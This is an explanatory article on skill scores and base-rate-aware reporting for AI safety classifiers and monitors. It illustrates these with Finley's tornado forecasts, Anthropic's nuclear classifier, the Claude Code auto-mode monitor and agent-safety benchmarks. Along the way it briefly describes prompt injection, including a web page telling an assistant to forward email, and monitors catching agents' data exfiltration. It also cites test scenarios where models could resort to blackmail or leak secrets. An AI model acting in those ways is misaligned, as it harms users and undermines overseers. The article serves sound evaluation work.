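# Skill scores and stratified reporting for AI safety classifiers, monitors and forecasts

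## Why a high accuracy figure can mean nothing

A skill score measures how much better a system does than a simple baseline, such as a rule that always gives the same answer. Stratified reporting gives a system's results separately for each setting or group of cases. Both practices come from weather forecasting. They matter for AI safety because developers now rely on automatic systems to catch dangerous requests and misbehaving AI models, and most of what those systems check is harmless. A system that never raises an alarm will therefore be right nearly all the time.

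A classifier labels a piece of content as harmful or harmless. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons and compared it to an email spam filter. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. The classifier has to tell a student's question about reactors from a request for help with a bomb. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, ran the classifier on a share of live Claude traffic, and offered the approach to other AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* both repeated the 96% figure.

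A monitor watches what an AI model does and flags suspected misbehaviour. One example is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a user's computer. By default, the agent used to ask the user's permission before running them. In "auto mode", the monitor, a second AI model, reviews the riskier commands and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind the decision to switch most users to this mode. In one test, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt had been replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

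A forecast is either a yes-or-no prediction or a probability for a future event. Weather forecasters give the chance of rain tomorrow, and researchers now ask language models for the probabilities of political and economic events. An airport that expects fog has to plan for it, and CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes in its guide to forecast verification that deliberate over-warning may be justified there because the consequences of missing fog are so serious.

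### The two-by-two table

Checking a yes-or-no system means comparing its answers with what turned out to be true. The system can be right in two ways and wrong in two, which gives a table with four cells. The numbers below come from CAWCR's invented example of a year of daily rain forecasts. For a classifier or monitor, "harmful" replaces "rain" and "flag" replaces "forecast of rain".

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
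|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| Forecast of no rain | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

Nearly every figure in a report on a classifier or monitor comes from these four cells.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all answers that are right | (82 + 222) / 365 = 83% |
| Base rate | share of cases in which the event occurs | 105 / 365 = 29% |
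| Detection rate | share of events that draw a flag | 82 / 105 = 78% |
| Miss rate | share of events that draw no flag | 23 / 105 = 22% |
| False-alarm rate | share of non-events that draw a flag | 38 / 260 = 15% |
| Precision | share of flags that are right | 82 / 120 = 68% |

Meteorologists also speak of a false alarm *ratio*, which is one minus the precision (here 32%) and easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate.

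The detection rate uses only the left-hand column and the false-alarm rate only the right-hand one. Accuracy mixes the two columns, and the base rate sets the mixture:

accuracy = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

If the event is rare, the first term is close to zero, and accuracy is roughly the share of uneventful cases that the system did not flag. A rule of never flagging anything gets all of those cases right, so its accuracy is one minus the base rate. In the rain example that is 71%, so the forecasters' 83% is a real improvement.

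A system is more accurate than "never flag" only if its hits outnumber its false alarms, meaning its precision is above 50%. This is because the two differ only on the cases the system flags, where "never flag" gets every hit wrong and every false alarm right. Precision above 50% is hard to reach when the event is rare, so a useful warning system may be no more accurate than "never flag".

Anthropic's nuclear classifier shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on the mix of prompts in the test set. On synthetic test prompts, Anthropic reported a detection rate of 94.8%, no false alarms and an overall accuracy of 96.2%. All the errors were therefore misses, which made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so roughly 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. Flagging every prompt would have been about 73% accurate on that test, clearly below the classifier's 96.2%.

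But live traffic is very different from that mixture. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were a request for weapons help (an invented figure), a rule that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate, and a reader who compared this with the classifier's 96% would wrongly conclude that the rule was better. The detection and false-alarm rates are more likely to carry over from test to deployment, though they may shift too. The test produced no false alarms, but in real use the classifier flagged some innocent conversations about nuclear weapons when news from the Middle East set off a wave of them. Anthropic gave no rate for these false alarms, but said that a later step, which summarizes flagged conversations together, recognized them as harmless.

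The coding experiment has a different gap. All 1,053 test commands were dangerous, so the result fills in only the left-hand column of the table. A monitor that blocked every command would have caught all of them. Ruling that out requires a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering account, reports that the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. Anthropic changed the monitor between the two tests, so the two figures don't describe exactly the same system, but they still make it very unlikely that the 89% came from blocking commands indiscriminately.

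### Thresholds and AUROC

Many classifiers and monitors give each case a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag the cases that score above a threshold someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it can raise the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but can't reduce either. A single pair of rates therefore describes a system at one threshold, and a developer who dislikes the pair can often get a different one by changing the threshold.

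Anthropic's auto mode illustrates the trade-off between wrongful blocks and missed dangerous actions, although its two settings differ by an extra round of review rather than by a threshold. A fast first filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Used alone, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. When the model then reasoned carefully about whatever the filter had flagged, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Which setting is better depends on how many interruptions a user will tolerate for each dangerous action caught, and accuracy doesn't reflect that.

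AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes a system across all its thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The harmful message has the higher score in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1. A system that gives every message the same score, such as one that always answers "harmless", gets 0.5, the same as chance.

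AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, which is both a strength and a weakness. With a threshold of 0.6 in the example, two of the three flags are right. If each harmless message is replaced with a hundred copies, the AUROC is still 0.83, but the same threshold produces two hits and a hundred false alarms. Precision drops from 67% to 2%, and a reviewer has to read 102 flagged messages instead of three.

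None of this tests calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the cases to which a system gives a 20% chance should turn out positive.

### Finley's tornadoes

The argument over accuracy began with tornadoes. From March to May 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental forecasts, normally twice a day, for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each one described conditions in a district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He published the results that July in the *American Meteorological Journal*, with percentages of correct forecasts mostly above 95%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled them into a table that has since become a textbook example:

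| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast of no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, which is 96.6%.

Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, replied two months later in the same journal. *Finley's Tornado Predictions* (Halbert, 2021) reprints the opening of his reply. Gilbert thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, but he objected that Finley had counted correct forecasts of a rare event together with correct forecasts of its absence, as if the two were equally hard. Anyone could match or beat Finley's percentages, he wrote, "without any study of the meteorological record", by predicting no tornado for every district every time. Over the whole set of forecasts, that rule would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

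Finley's own breakdown shows where he lost ground. The percentages for "never a tornado" follow from the counts that Murphy reprints.

| Forecasts | Hits | False alarms | Finley's accuracy | "Never a tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 6 | 37 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8-hour | 11 | 14 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 8 | 2 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16-hour | 3 | 19 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

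The row for 8-hour forecasts in May is the exception, and the only one in which hits outnumber false alarms. Its ten tornado forecasts are little evidence, though. Neither the pooled accuracy of 96.6% nor the pooled comparison with "never" shows how much the rows differ.

Finley's forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of the time when he forecast one, compared with 0.9% of the time when he forecast none. His detection rate was 55%, with a false-alarm rate of only 2.6%, whereas the rule that beat him on accuracy would have given no warning of any of the 51 tornadoes. He did over-warn: CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* reports that he predicted tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred. The record may exaggerate this slightly. Finley noted that his 800-odd reporting stations could not cover the ground, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that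 nobody reported. His accuracy looked excellent on its own and worthless next to that of always forecasting "no tornado", and both impressions were wrong.

Gilbert then proposed a measure that subtracted the hits a forecaster could expect by luck, and he called the remainder "skill". The philosopher C. S. Peirce answered in *Science* before the end of the year with *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle offered another measure early in 1885. These measures were the first skill scores for yes-or-no forecasts, and later meteorologists reinvented several of them under new names, apparently without knowing it. In 1888 Doolittle wrote that the fallacy lay in "averaging the percentages of verification of heterogeneous classes of predictions", and warned that correcting such an average for chance would only make it harder to see that it was worthless.

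The forecasts ended for other reasons. The Signal Service banned the word "tornado" from official forecasts, and the ban lasted for decades under its successor, the Weather Bureau. NOAA, which runs the US weather service today, attributes the ban to the limits of the observing network and fear of mass panic.

Gilbert had asked, in effect, what Finley's forecasts were better than. H. A. Hazen, whom Murphy also covers, raised a different problem in 1887. Some districts had many tornadoes and others few. Tornadoes were also very likely on perhaps 50 "special days" a year, so success on those days was a different achievement from success on the rest.

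Both points apply to the monitor in Claude Code. Its 17% miss rate is a large improvement for a user who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and arguably a step backwards for one who reads every command carefully. Anthropic wrote that whether the rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The miss rate also varies with the cases tested. The monitor missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, but 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data. Readers therefore need to know the baseline and the cases tested before they can use a figure for a classifier, monitor or forecast.

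## Skill scores for yes-or-no decisions

A skill score builds the baseline into the figure. It takes some measure of performance, such as accuracy, and works out how far the system gets from the baseline's score towards a perfect one:

skill = (score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

A perfect system scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes the score as the gain in accuracy over the baseline, divided by the gain a perfect forecast would bring.

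Finley's tornado forecasts make a simple example, with accuracy as the measure and "never a tornado" as the baseline. Of the 2,803 cases, Finley got 2,708 right and the baseline would have got 2,752:

skill = (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44 / 51 = −0.86

The −44 is Finley's 28 hits minus his 72 false alarms, and the 51 is the number of tornadoes. For any system, skill in accuracy relative to "never flag" is hits minus false alarms, divided by the number of events.

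The score has no lower limit, because the formula divides by the baseline's room for improvement, which is small when the baseline is very accurate. A forecaster who got all 2,803 cases wrong would score −2,752/51, or about −54, and with fewer tornadoes the score would be even lower. Useful systems can also score well below zero. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, catches all 50 harmful ones and raises 300 false alarms. Its skill is (50 − 300)/50, or −5, though most developers would be very pleased with it. A large negative score may therefore be due more to the event being rare than to the system being bad.

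CAWCR notes that the lowest possible score depends on the measure and the baseline. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* describes a scale on which 100 is perfect, 0 is chance and −50 is the worst possible forecast. The formula gives −50 when a forecast gets every answer wrong and chance would get a third right: (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −1/2.

### The Heidke, Peirce and equitable threat scores

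The classic skill scores compare a forecaster with a baseline that issues the same number of warnings at random, instead of one that never flags anything.

If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, they would have hit 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes on average. His 2,703 forecasts of no tornado would have been right 2,653.8 times. In total, he would have been right 2,655.6 times by chance. He was right 2,708 times, which is 52.4 more.

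The **Heidke score** puts these numbers into the general formula, with accuracy as the measure and luck as the baseline:

Heidke = (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 52.4 / 147.4 = 0.36

Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reports a Heidke skill score of 0.365 for Finley's forecasts, but his own formula gives 0.355. He traces the score to Doolittle in 1888 and Heidke in 1926. Outside meteorology it is better known as Cohen's kappa, which researchers use to check whether two people labelling the same material agree more often than they would by chance.

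The **Peirce score** is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

Peirce = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52

The Peirce score also measures skill relative to luck. A perfect forecaster would have issued 51 tornado forecasts and been right all 2,803 times, while 51 random tornado forecasts would have given 2,702.9 correct answers on average. The perfect forecaster's gain over luck is 100.1, and Finley's gain of 52.4 is 52% of that. Fowler, Bullock and Brown, in *Transformed Skill Scores*, point out that this doesn't quite fit the general formula, because the baseline in the numerator assumes Finley's number of warnings and the baseline in the denominator assumes the correct number. It fits exactly if accuracy is replaced with balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases left unflagged. Any constant answer gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5,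 so skill is (balanced accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), which equals the Peirce score. Finley's balanced accuracy is 0.76, which gives a skill of 0.52.

The **equitable threat score** starts from the threat score, which leaves out correct negatives altogether: hits divided by hits, misses and false alarms together. For Finley that is 28/123, or 0.23. Subtracting the 1.8 lucky hits from the top and the bottom gives

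equitable threat score = (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.22

Sources use different names for these scores. METplus' *Binary Categorical Skill Scores*, a guide to forecast-checking software, lists all three among the most popular skill scores. It calls the Peirce score the Hanssen-Kuipers discriminant and the equitable threat score the Gilbert skill score. Stephenson uses "Gilbert skill score" for the threat score without the correction, so the Gilbert skill score he gives for Finley is 0.228.

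All three scores divide the same gain, 52.4 more correct answers than expected by luck, by different amounts. The equitable threat score fits this description once you double the top and bottom of its fraction.

| Score | Gain over luck | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 52.4 | 100.1, a perfect forecaster's gain over luck | 0.52 |
| Heidke | 52.4 | 147.4, the gain plus Finley's 95 errors | 0.36 |
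| Equitable threat | 52.4 | 242.4, the gain plus twice his 95 errors | 0.22 |

Most of Finley's 95 errors were false alarms, which barely affect the Peirce score. One more miss would lower it by 1/51 and one more false alarm by 1/2,752, so a miss lowers the score 54 times as much. Stephenson counts this as a weakness. If Finley had kept his 28 hits and raised no false alarms, his Peirce score would have risen only from 0.52 to 0.55, while his Heidke score would have risen from 0.36 to 0.71 and his equitable threat score from 0.22 to 0.54.

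*Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) shows that the Heidke and Peirce scores are equal when the base rate is one half or when the system flags as many cases as there are events. The gap is wide for Finley because he over-warned. In CAWCR's rain example, the forecasters predicted rain on 33% of days and it fell on 29%, and the Peirce and Heidke scores are close, at 0.63 and 0.61. The equitable threat score for the same example is 0.44. This score always equals Heidke / (2 − Heidke), so it is lower than Heidke for any system with some skill but ranks systems in the same order.

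Stephenson also considered a way to cheat. If Finley had thrown away about half of his tornado forecasts at random, leaving 14 hits and 37 false alarms, his accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, even though he had only destroyed information. The Peirce and Heidke scores would both have fallen to 0.26.

### Equitability

Accuracy lacks a property that the meteorologists Gandin and Murphy named equitability in 1992. An equitable score has the same expected value, usually zero, for every constant answer and every random answer.

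Hogan and colleagues explain why this matters with two forecasters who both guess, one saying "yes" 10% of the time and the other 90%. If a measure gives the second guesser a higher score, a skilled forecaster who says "yes" 10% of the time will beat the first guesser but may still rank below the second. The skilled forecaster could then score better by ignoring the evidence and guessing "yes" more often.

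Gandin and Murphy also required the score to be a weighted sum of the four cells of the table, with weights that depend only on the base rate. Only the Peirce score and simple rescalings of it meet both requirements. Hogan and colleagues argue for dropping the weighted-sum requirement, since a score can treat all guessers alike without it, and the Heidke score would then qualify too.

Despite its name, the equitable threat score doesn't give random guessing an average score of zero. Suppose a test has four cases, two of them harmful, and a system flags two at random. One time in six, it flags both harmful cases and scores 1. Four times in six, it flags one harmful and one harmless case and scores 0. One time in six, it flags both harmless cases and scores −1/3. The average is 0.11. The Heidke scores for the same outcomes are 1, 0 and −1, which average to zero. In practice the flaw is minor,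 because the expected score for guessing drops below 0.01 once the test has more than about 30 cases.

Scores designed for rare events can have a much larger problem. One of them uses the odds ratio, which is hits times correct negatives, divided by misses times false alarms. Finley's odds ratio is 45, and rescaling it to run from −1 to 1 gives 0.96, which makes his forecasts look nearly perfect. Hogan and colleagues report that with a base rate of 2% and 1,000 cases, random forecasts average around −0.5 on scores of this type. They report that the bias shrinks to 0.01 only above 25,000 cases, but few AI safety test sets are that large.

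### F1 and the R-Judge audit

F1 is one of the most common metrics for classifiers. It is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. In terms of the table,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Finley's F1 is 56/151, or 0.37. F1 is the threat score T on a different scale, 2T/(1 + T), so it also leaves out correct negatives. Gilbert proposed the threat score in 1884. He saw that it would give "always yes" and "always no" different scores, and he offered the version without lucky hits as an alternative. F1 also includes lucky hits, and subtracting them in the same way gives 52.4/147.4, which is the Heidke score.

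A system that flags every case as harmful has a detection rate of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b). That is 0.02 when 1% of cases are harmful, 0.67 when half are and 0.89 when 80% are. A system that flags nothing gets 0. The larger the share of harmful cases in a test set, the higher the F1 a system can get without distinguishing them from harmless ones.

R-Judge, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a language model can identify unsafe behavior in records of what an AI agent did. Its headline metric is F1. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited it and three other agent-safety benchmarks, using models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge's current release has 571 records, and 301 of them (52.7%) are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690. Of the 21 models that gave usable answers, five scored lower, between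 0.30 and 0.57.

The balanced accuracies and the F1 scores of "always unsafe" and o3-mini in the table below come from Wang and colleagues. The other values are calculated from their rounded figures, so the last digit is approximate.

| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
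| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

F1 fails most clearly in the comparison between o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the harmless records, more than any other model in the main comparison, but missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B labeled almost everything unsafe. The two models have the same F1, and o3-mini's exact figure of 0.702 is only 0.012 above that of the constant answer. That margin is smaller than the typical sampling error of a model's F1 on this benchmark, about 0.018. Balanced accuracy and the Heidke score both separate the models clearly, with Heidke scores of about 0.51 for o3-mini and 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B.

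Wang and colleagues say that all five models scoring below the constant answer can tell safe from unsafe records. This is fair for GPT-4.1-nano but generous for Claude-3-Haiku, whose balanced accuracy of 0.51 is within sampling error of chance. F1 is higher for models that are good at recognizing both safe and unsafe records, as DeepSeek-V3's result shows, but a reader who sees only an F1 of 0.70 can't know whether the model is cautious, indiscriminate or something in between. The models are no longer current, but the constant answer's score depends only on the mix of records, so 0.690 is also the baseline for newer models.

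The choice of metric also affects the wider debate over whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' results on R-Judge with those on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

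| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Detection rate | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Share of harmless records left unflagged | +0.16 | +0.07 |

R-Judge looks largely like another knowledge test when models are scored by F1, but it looks unrelated to knowledge when they are scored by the share of harmless records they leave unflagged. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the metrics' definitions, since F1 and balanced accuracy include the detection rate and the share of harmless records left unflagged doesn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detection rate alone has a correlation of only 0.40 with MMLU. Another likely reason is that models differ in how readily they say "unsafe". A model that says it more readily detects more unsafe records but also flags more harmless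 ones. This makes each rate noisier on its own, but the effect partly cancels out in balanced accuracy.

These correlations come from few models and one run of each. The correlation between MMLU and the share of harmless records left unflagged was 0.85 on the first nine models but 0.16 on all 20. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, also disappeared with more models, with the correlation going from −0.64 on seven models to +0.02 on 18. The contrast between the metrics is more robust, since it remained when Wang and colleagues left out each developer's models in turn.

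Even the sign of a result can depend on the metric. The audit also compared R-Judge with fictional scenarios in which models could resort to blackmail or leak secrets. After an adjustment for general knowledge, models that left more harmless records unflagged behaved somewhat better in the scenarios (+0.41), and models with higher detection rates behaved somewhat worse (−0.46). Neither figure was statistically significant, but two researchers who each had only one of them could have reached opposite conclusions about whether models that do better on R-Judge also behave better.

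### OpenAI's g-mean squared

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, faced the base-rate problem in another form. They wanted to compare how well a monitor can spot misbehaviour in different AI models, for example by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Some models misbehave more often than others, so the base rate changes from model to model. Accuracy and F1 would change with it, even if the monitor were equally good at catching each model. They chose this measure instead:

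g-mean squared = detection rate × share of harmless cases left unflagged

The plain g-mean is the square root of this product, the geometric mean of the two rates. Guan and colleagues square it to penalize failures more sharply. Their monitors rarely raised false alarms, so the second factor was often close to 1 and the result close to the detection rate, which makes it easy to interpret. (For tests that compare a model's behaviour with and without some change to its instructions, they designed a variant.)

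G-mean squared doesn't depend on the base rate, and a constant answer gets 0 because one of the two factors is always 0. Random answers score higher. A coin flip gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as Guan and colleagues note, and a monitor that flags a share q of cases at random gets q(1 − q), or 0.09 if it flags 10%. The measure is therefore not equitable. A monitor that catches 20% of misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm has a g-mean squared of 0.20, which is lower than the coin flip's 0.25 even though all of the monitor's flags are right and the coin flip carries no information. The Peirce score is 0.20 for the monitor and 0 for the coin flip.

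Using the coin as the baseline in the general skill formula doesn't fix this, because constant answers then score −1/3. No way of guessing has an expected score above 0.25, so results well above that reflect real discrimination, but results below it are ambiguous and need careful interpretation. On R-Judge, Claude-3-Haiku would score about 0.25 and Llama-3.1-8B about 0.04, although neither did much better than guessing, with balanced accuracies of 0.51 and 0.52.

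### The Matthews correlation and the effect of the base rate

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between flags and outcomes, each coded as 0 or 1. In 1885, according to Stephenson, Doolittle proposed using its square to check forecasts. Stephenson gives the square as 0.142 for Finley's table, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.38.

The Matthews correlation is the geometric mean of two differences. The first is the Peirce score, which is 0.52 for Finley. The second is how often a tornado followed a "tornado" forecast (28%) minus how often one followed a "no tornado" forecast (0.9%), which is 0.27. Finley's Matthews correlation is therefore √(0.523 × 0.272) = 0.38. A system scores high only if it catches most events and is right when it raises a flag. Random answers score zero on average. Constant answers give 0/0, which software commonly reports as 0.

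The effect of the base rate on each score is easiest to see when the monitor stays the same. Guan and colleagues use the example of a monitor that flags 99% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones. The table extends their example to the other scores.

| Score | Half of cases harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| g-mean squared | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
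| Matthews | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Heidke | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| F1 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Equitable threat | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The monitor is the same in every column, but when only 0.1% of cases are harmful, 91% of its flags are false alarms. Four of the scores fall as the flags become less useful, while two stay at 0.98.

### Which score for which purpose

The Peirce score is the best default for comparing systems across test sets, or monitors across AI models that misbehave at different rates. Balanced accuracy is the same measure, rescaled so that guessing gets 0.5. When harm is rare, both scores can be high even if most flagged cases are harmless. A developer who set the threshold to maximize the Peirce score would flag every case whose chance of harm was above the base rate. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, that includes cases with a 99.8% chance of being harmless.

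The Heidke score and the Matthews correlation are suited to measuring how well a system's flags match reality in one particular stream of cases. The test cases need to have the same base rate as the intended deployment, because a score from a test set that is half harmful will greatly overstate performance where harm is rare. A difference in Heidke scores between two test sets may come entirely from a difference in their base rates. The equitable threat score adds little to the Heidke score except comparability with weather forecasts.

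F1 is useful when nobody can sensibly count the correct negatives. For example, there is no natural way to count the moments when an agent that works for hours didn't misbehave, and the Peirce and Heidke scores both need that count. Stephenson makes the same argument for the threat score. A developer who reports F1 should also report the F1 of a classifier that labels everything harmful, which is 2b/(1 + b), where b is the base rate. G-mean squared works well for strong monitors with few false alarms but badly for weak ones.

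All of these scores depend on the threshold and on how hard the test cases were. Each also sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, and a user might choose a different weighting. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the full two-by-two table, from which a reader can compute every score in this section.

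## Choosing the baseline for a classifier or monitor

Constant answers and random flags are the easiest baselines to beat. A positive Peirce or Heidke score means a system's flags carry some information about harm, but a search for the word "bomb" might also score above zero. A developer deciding whether to pay for a classifier needs to know whether it does better than a cheaper alternative or the safeguards the product already has. Forecasters similarly choose whether to compare a model with a base rate or with market prices.

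The table lists common baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the claim that a system earns by beating each one.

| Baseline | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A constant answer, such as "never flag" | The system is better than nothing on this metric |
| Random flags at the same flag rate | The flags carry some information about harm |
| A list of keywords | The system does more than spot suspicious phrases |
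| A classifier trained on word counts | It does more than learn the vocabulary of harmful examples |
| A short program written for the task | The task needs something more complex than a few fixed rules |
| A cheaper model | The extra cost buys extra accuracy |
| The safeguards already in place | Adding the system would catch harm that now gets through |

### From keywords to cheaper models

A prompt injection is text meant to override an AI system's instructions, such as a sentence on a web page telling an assistant to forward the user's email. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested several prompt injection detectors. The simplest was a list of patterns, including phrases that tell the model to disregard earlier instructions. They also trained a classifier on counts of single words and word pairs, and fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, on the same data.

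The test included 872 harmless prompts about security and related topics, taken from public collections. Shire and Kim looked for thresholds that minimized false alarms on these prompts while keeping F1 on the main test at 0.95 or higher. The lowest false-alarm rates were 24% for word counts, 23% for DeBERTa and 28% for DistilBERT. The two language models' rates had standard deviations of 6 and 10 percentage points across training runs, so neither had a clear advantage over word counts on this measure. The prompts were chosen to provoke false alarms, so the rates would be lower in ordinary traffic.

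Word counts are also a useful check on monitors that read a model's internal activations. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), classifiers based on word counts performed nearly as well as such monitors.

A less obvious baseline is to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 18 datasets, most of which contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. For those, the source determines the label, and a classifier trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin also tested a probe, a simple statistical model that reads a language model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar kinds of attack rather than from losing the source as a clue, but 0.996 still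 overstates how well the probe would do on new data.

A very simple rule can expose a faulty test. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) wrote 40 scenarios in which a monitor had to notice that an AI service had given one customer another customer's data. Two language models checked the scenarios and agreed that no single exchange revealed the answer. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a rule that flagged high values would have beaten chance. After Xu rebuilt the test without this bias, the average score of monitors given the customer's true data fell from 90% to 68%.

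When computing power matters, the right baseline is a model that uses less of it. Probes reuse computation that the monitored model already performs, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites an estimate that they need about a millionth of the computing power of a separate language-model monitor. They aren't always less accurate. At equal false-alarm rates, Fomin's probes did better than two of Meta's classifiers and a Llama model used as a judge, both on prompt injections in outside content and on attacks against agents.

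### Incremental skill over existing safeguards

Many language models refuse most harmful requests on their own. Flagging a request the model would have refused prevents no further harm, so a classifier's benefit depends on the requests the model would answer. Its incremental skill is its detection rate among the harmful cases that existing safeguards let through.

Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests, of which the model refuses 800 and answers 200. A developer can add one of two classifiers:

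| | Refused by the model | Answered by the model | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by classifier A | 800 | 100 | 900 (90%) |
| Flagged by classifier B | 420 | 180 | 600 (60%) |

Classifier A detects 90% of harmful requests overall but only 50% of those the model answers. Classifier B has a much lower overall detection rate, but it would stop 180 harmful answers where A would stop 100. The general skill formula gives the same result when the baseline is the model alone. The model stops 80% of the harmful requests by itself, and adding A raises this to 90%, so A's skill is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Adding B raises it to 98%, so B's skill is (0.98 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.9.

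Overlap between the classifier and the model's refusals still has some value as a backup, because the classifier might still catch an attack that gets past the refusals. A classifier that flags everything has a perfect incremental detection rate, so this rate is only comparable between classifiers with equal false-alarm rates.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this for seven safeguards. Karne used a language model to write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT replied to every version eight times, and a request counted as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 blunt requests, 71 direct ones and 340 indirect ones.

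Four of the safeguards were classifiers that read the text of the request, and three were monitors that read Gemma's activations. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The results for the indirect requests were:

| Safeguard | Detection rate, all | Refused by Gemma | Answered by Gemma | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 59% | 63% | 55% | 0.86 |
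| WildGuard (text) | 54% | 63% | 47% | 0.96 |
| Attention probe (activations) | 45% | 71% | 22% | 0.92 |
| Latent Guard (activations) | 44% | 66% | 24% | 0.83 |
| Linear probe (activations) | 43% | 67% | 21% | 0.91 |
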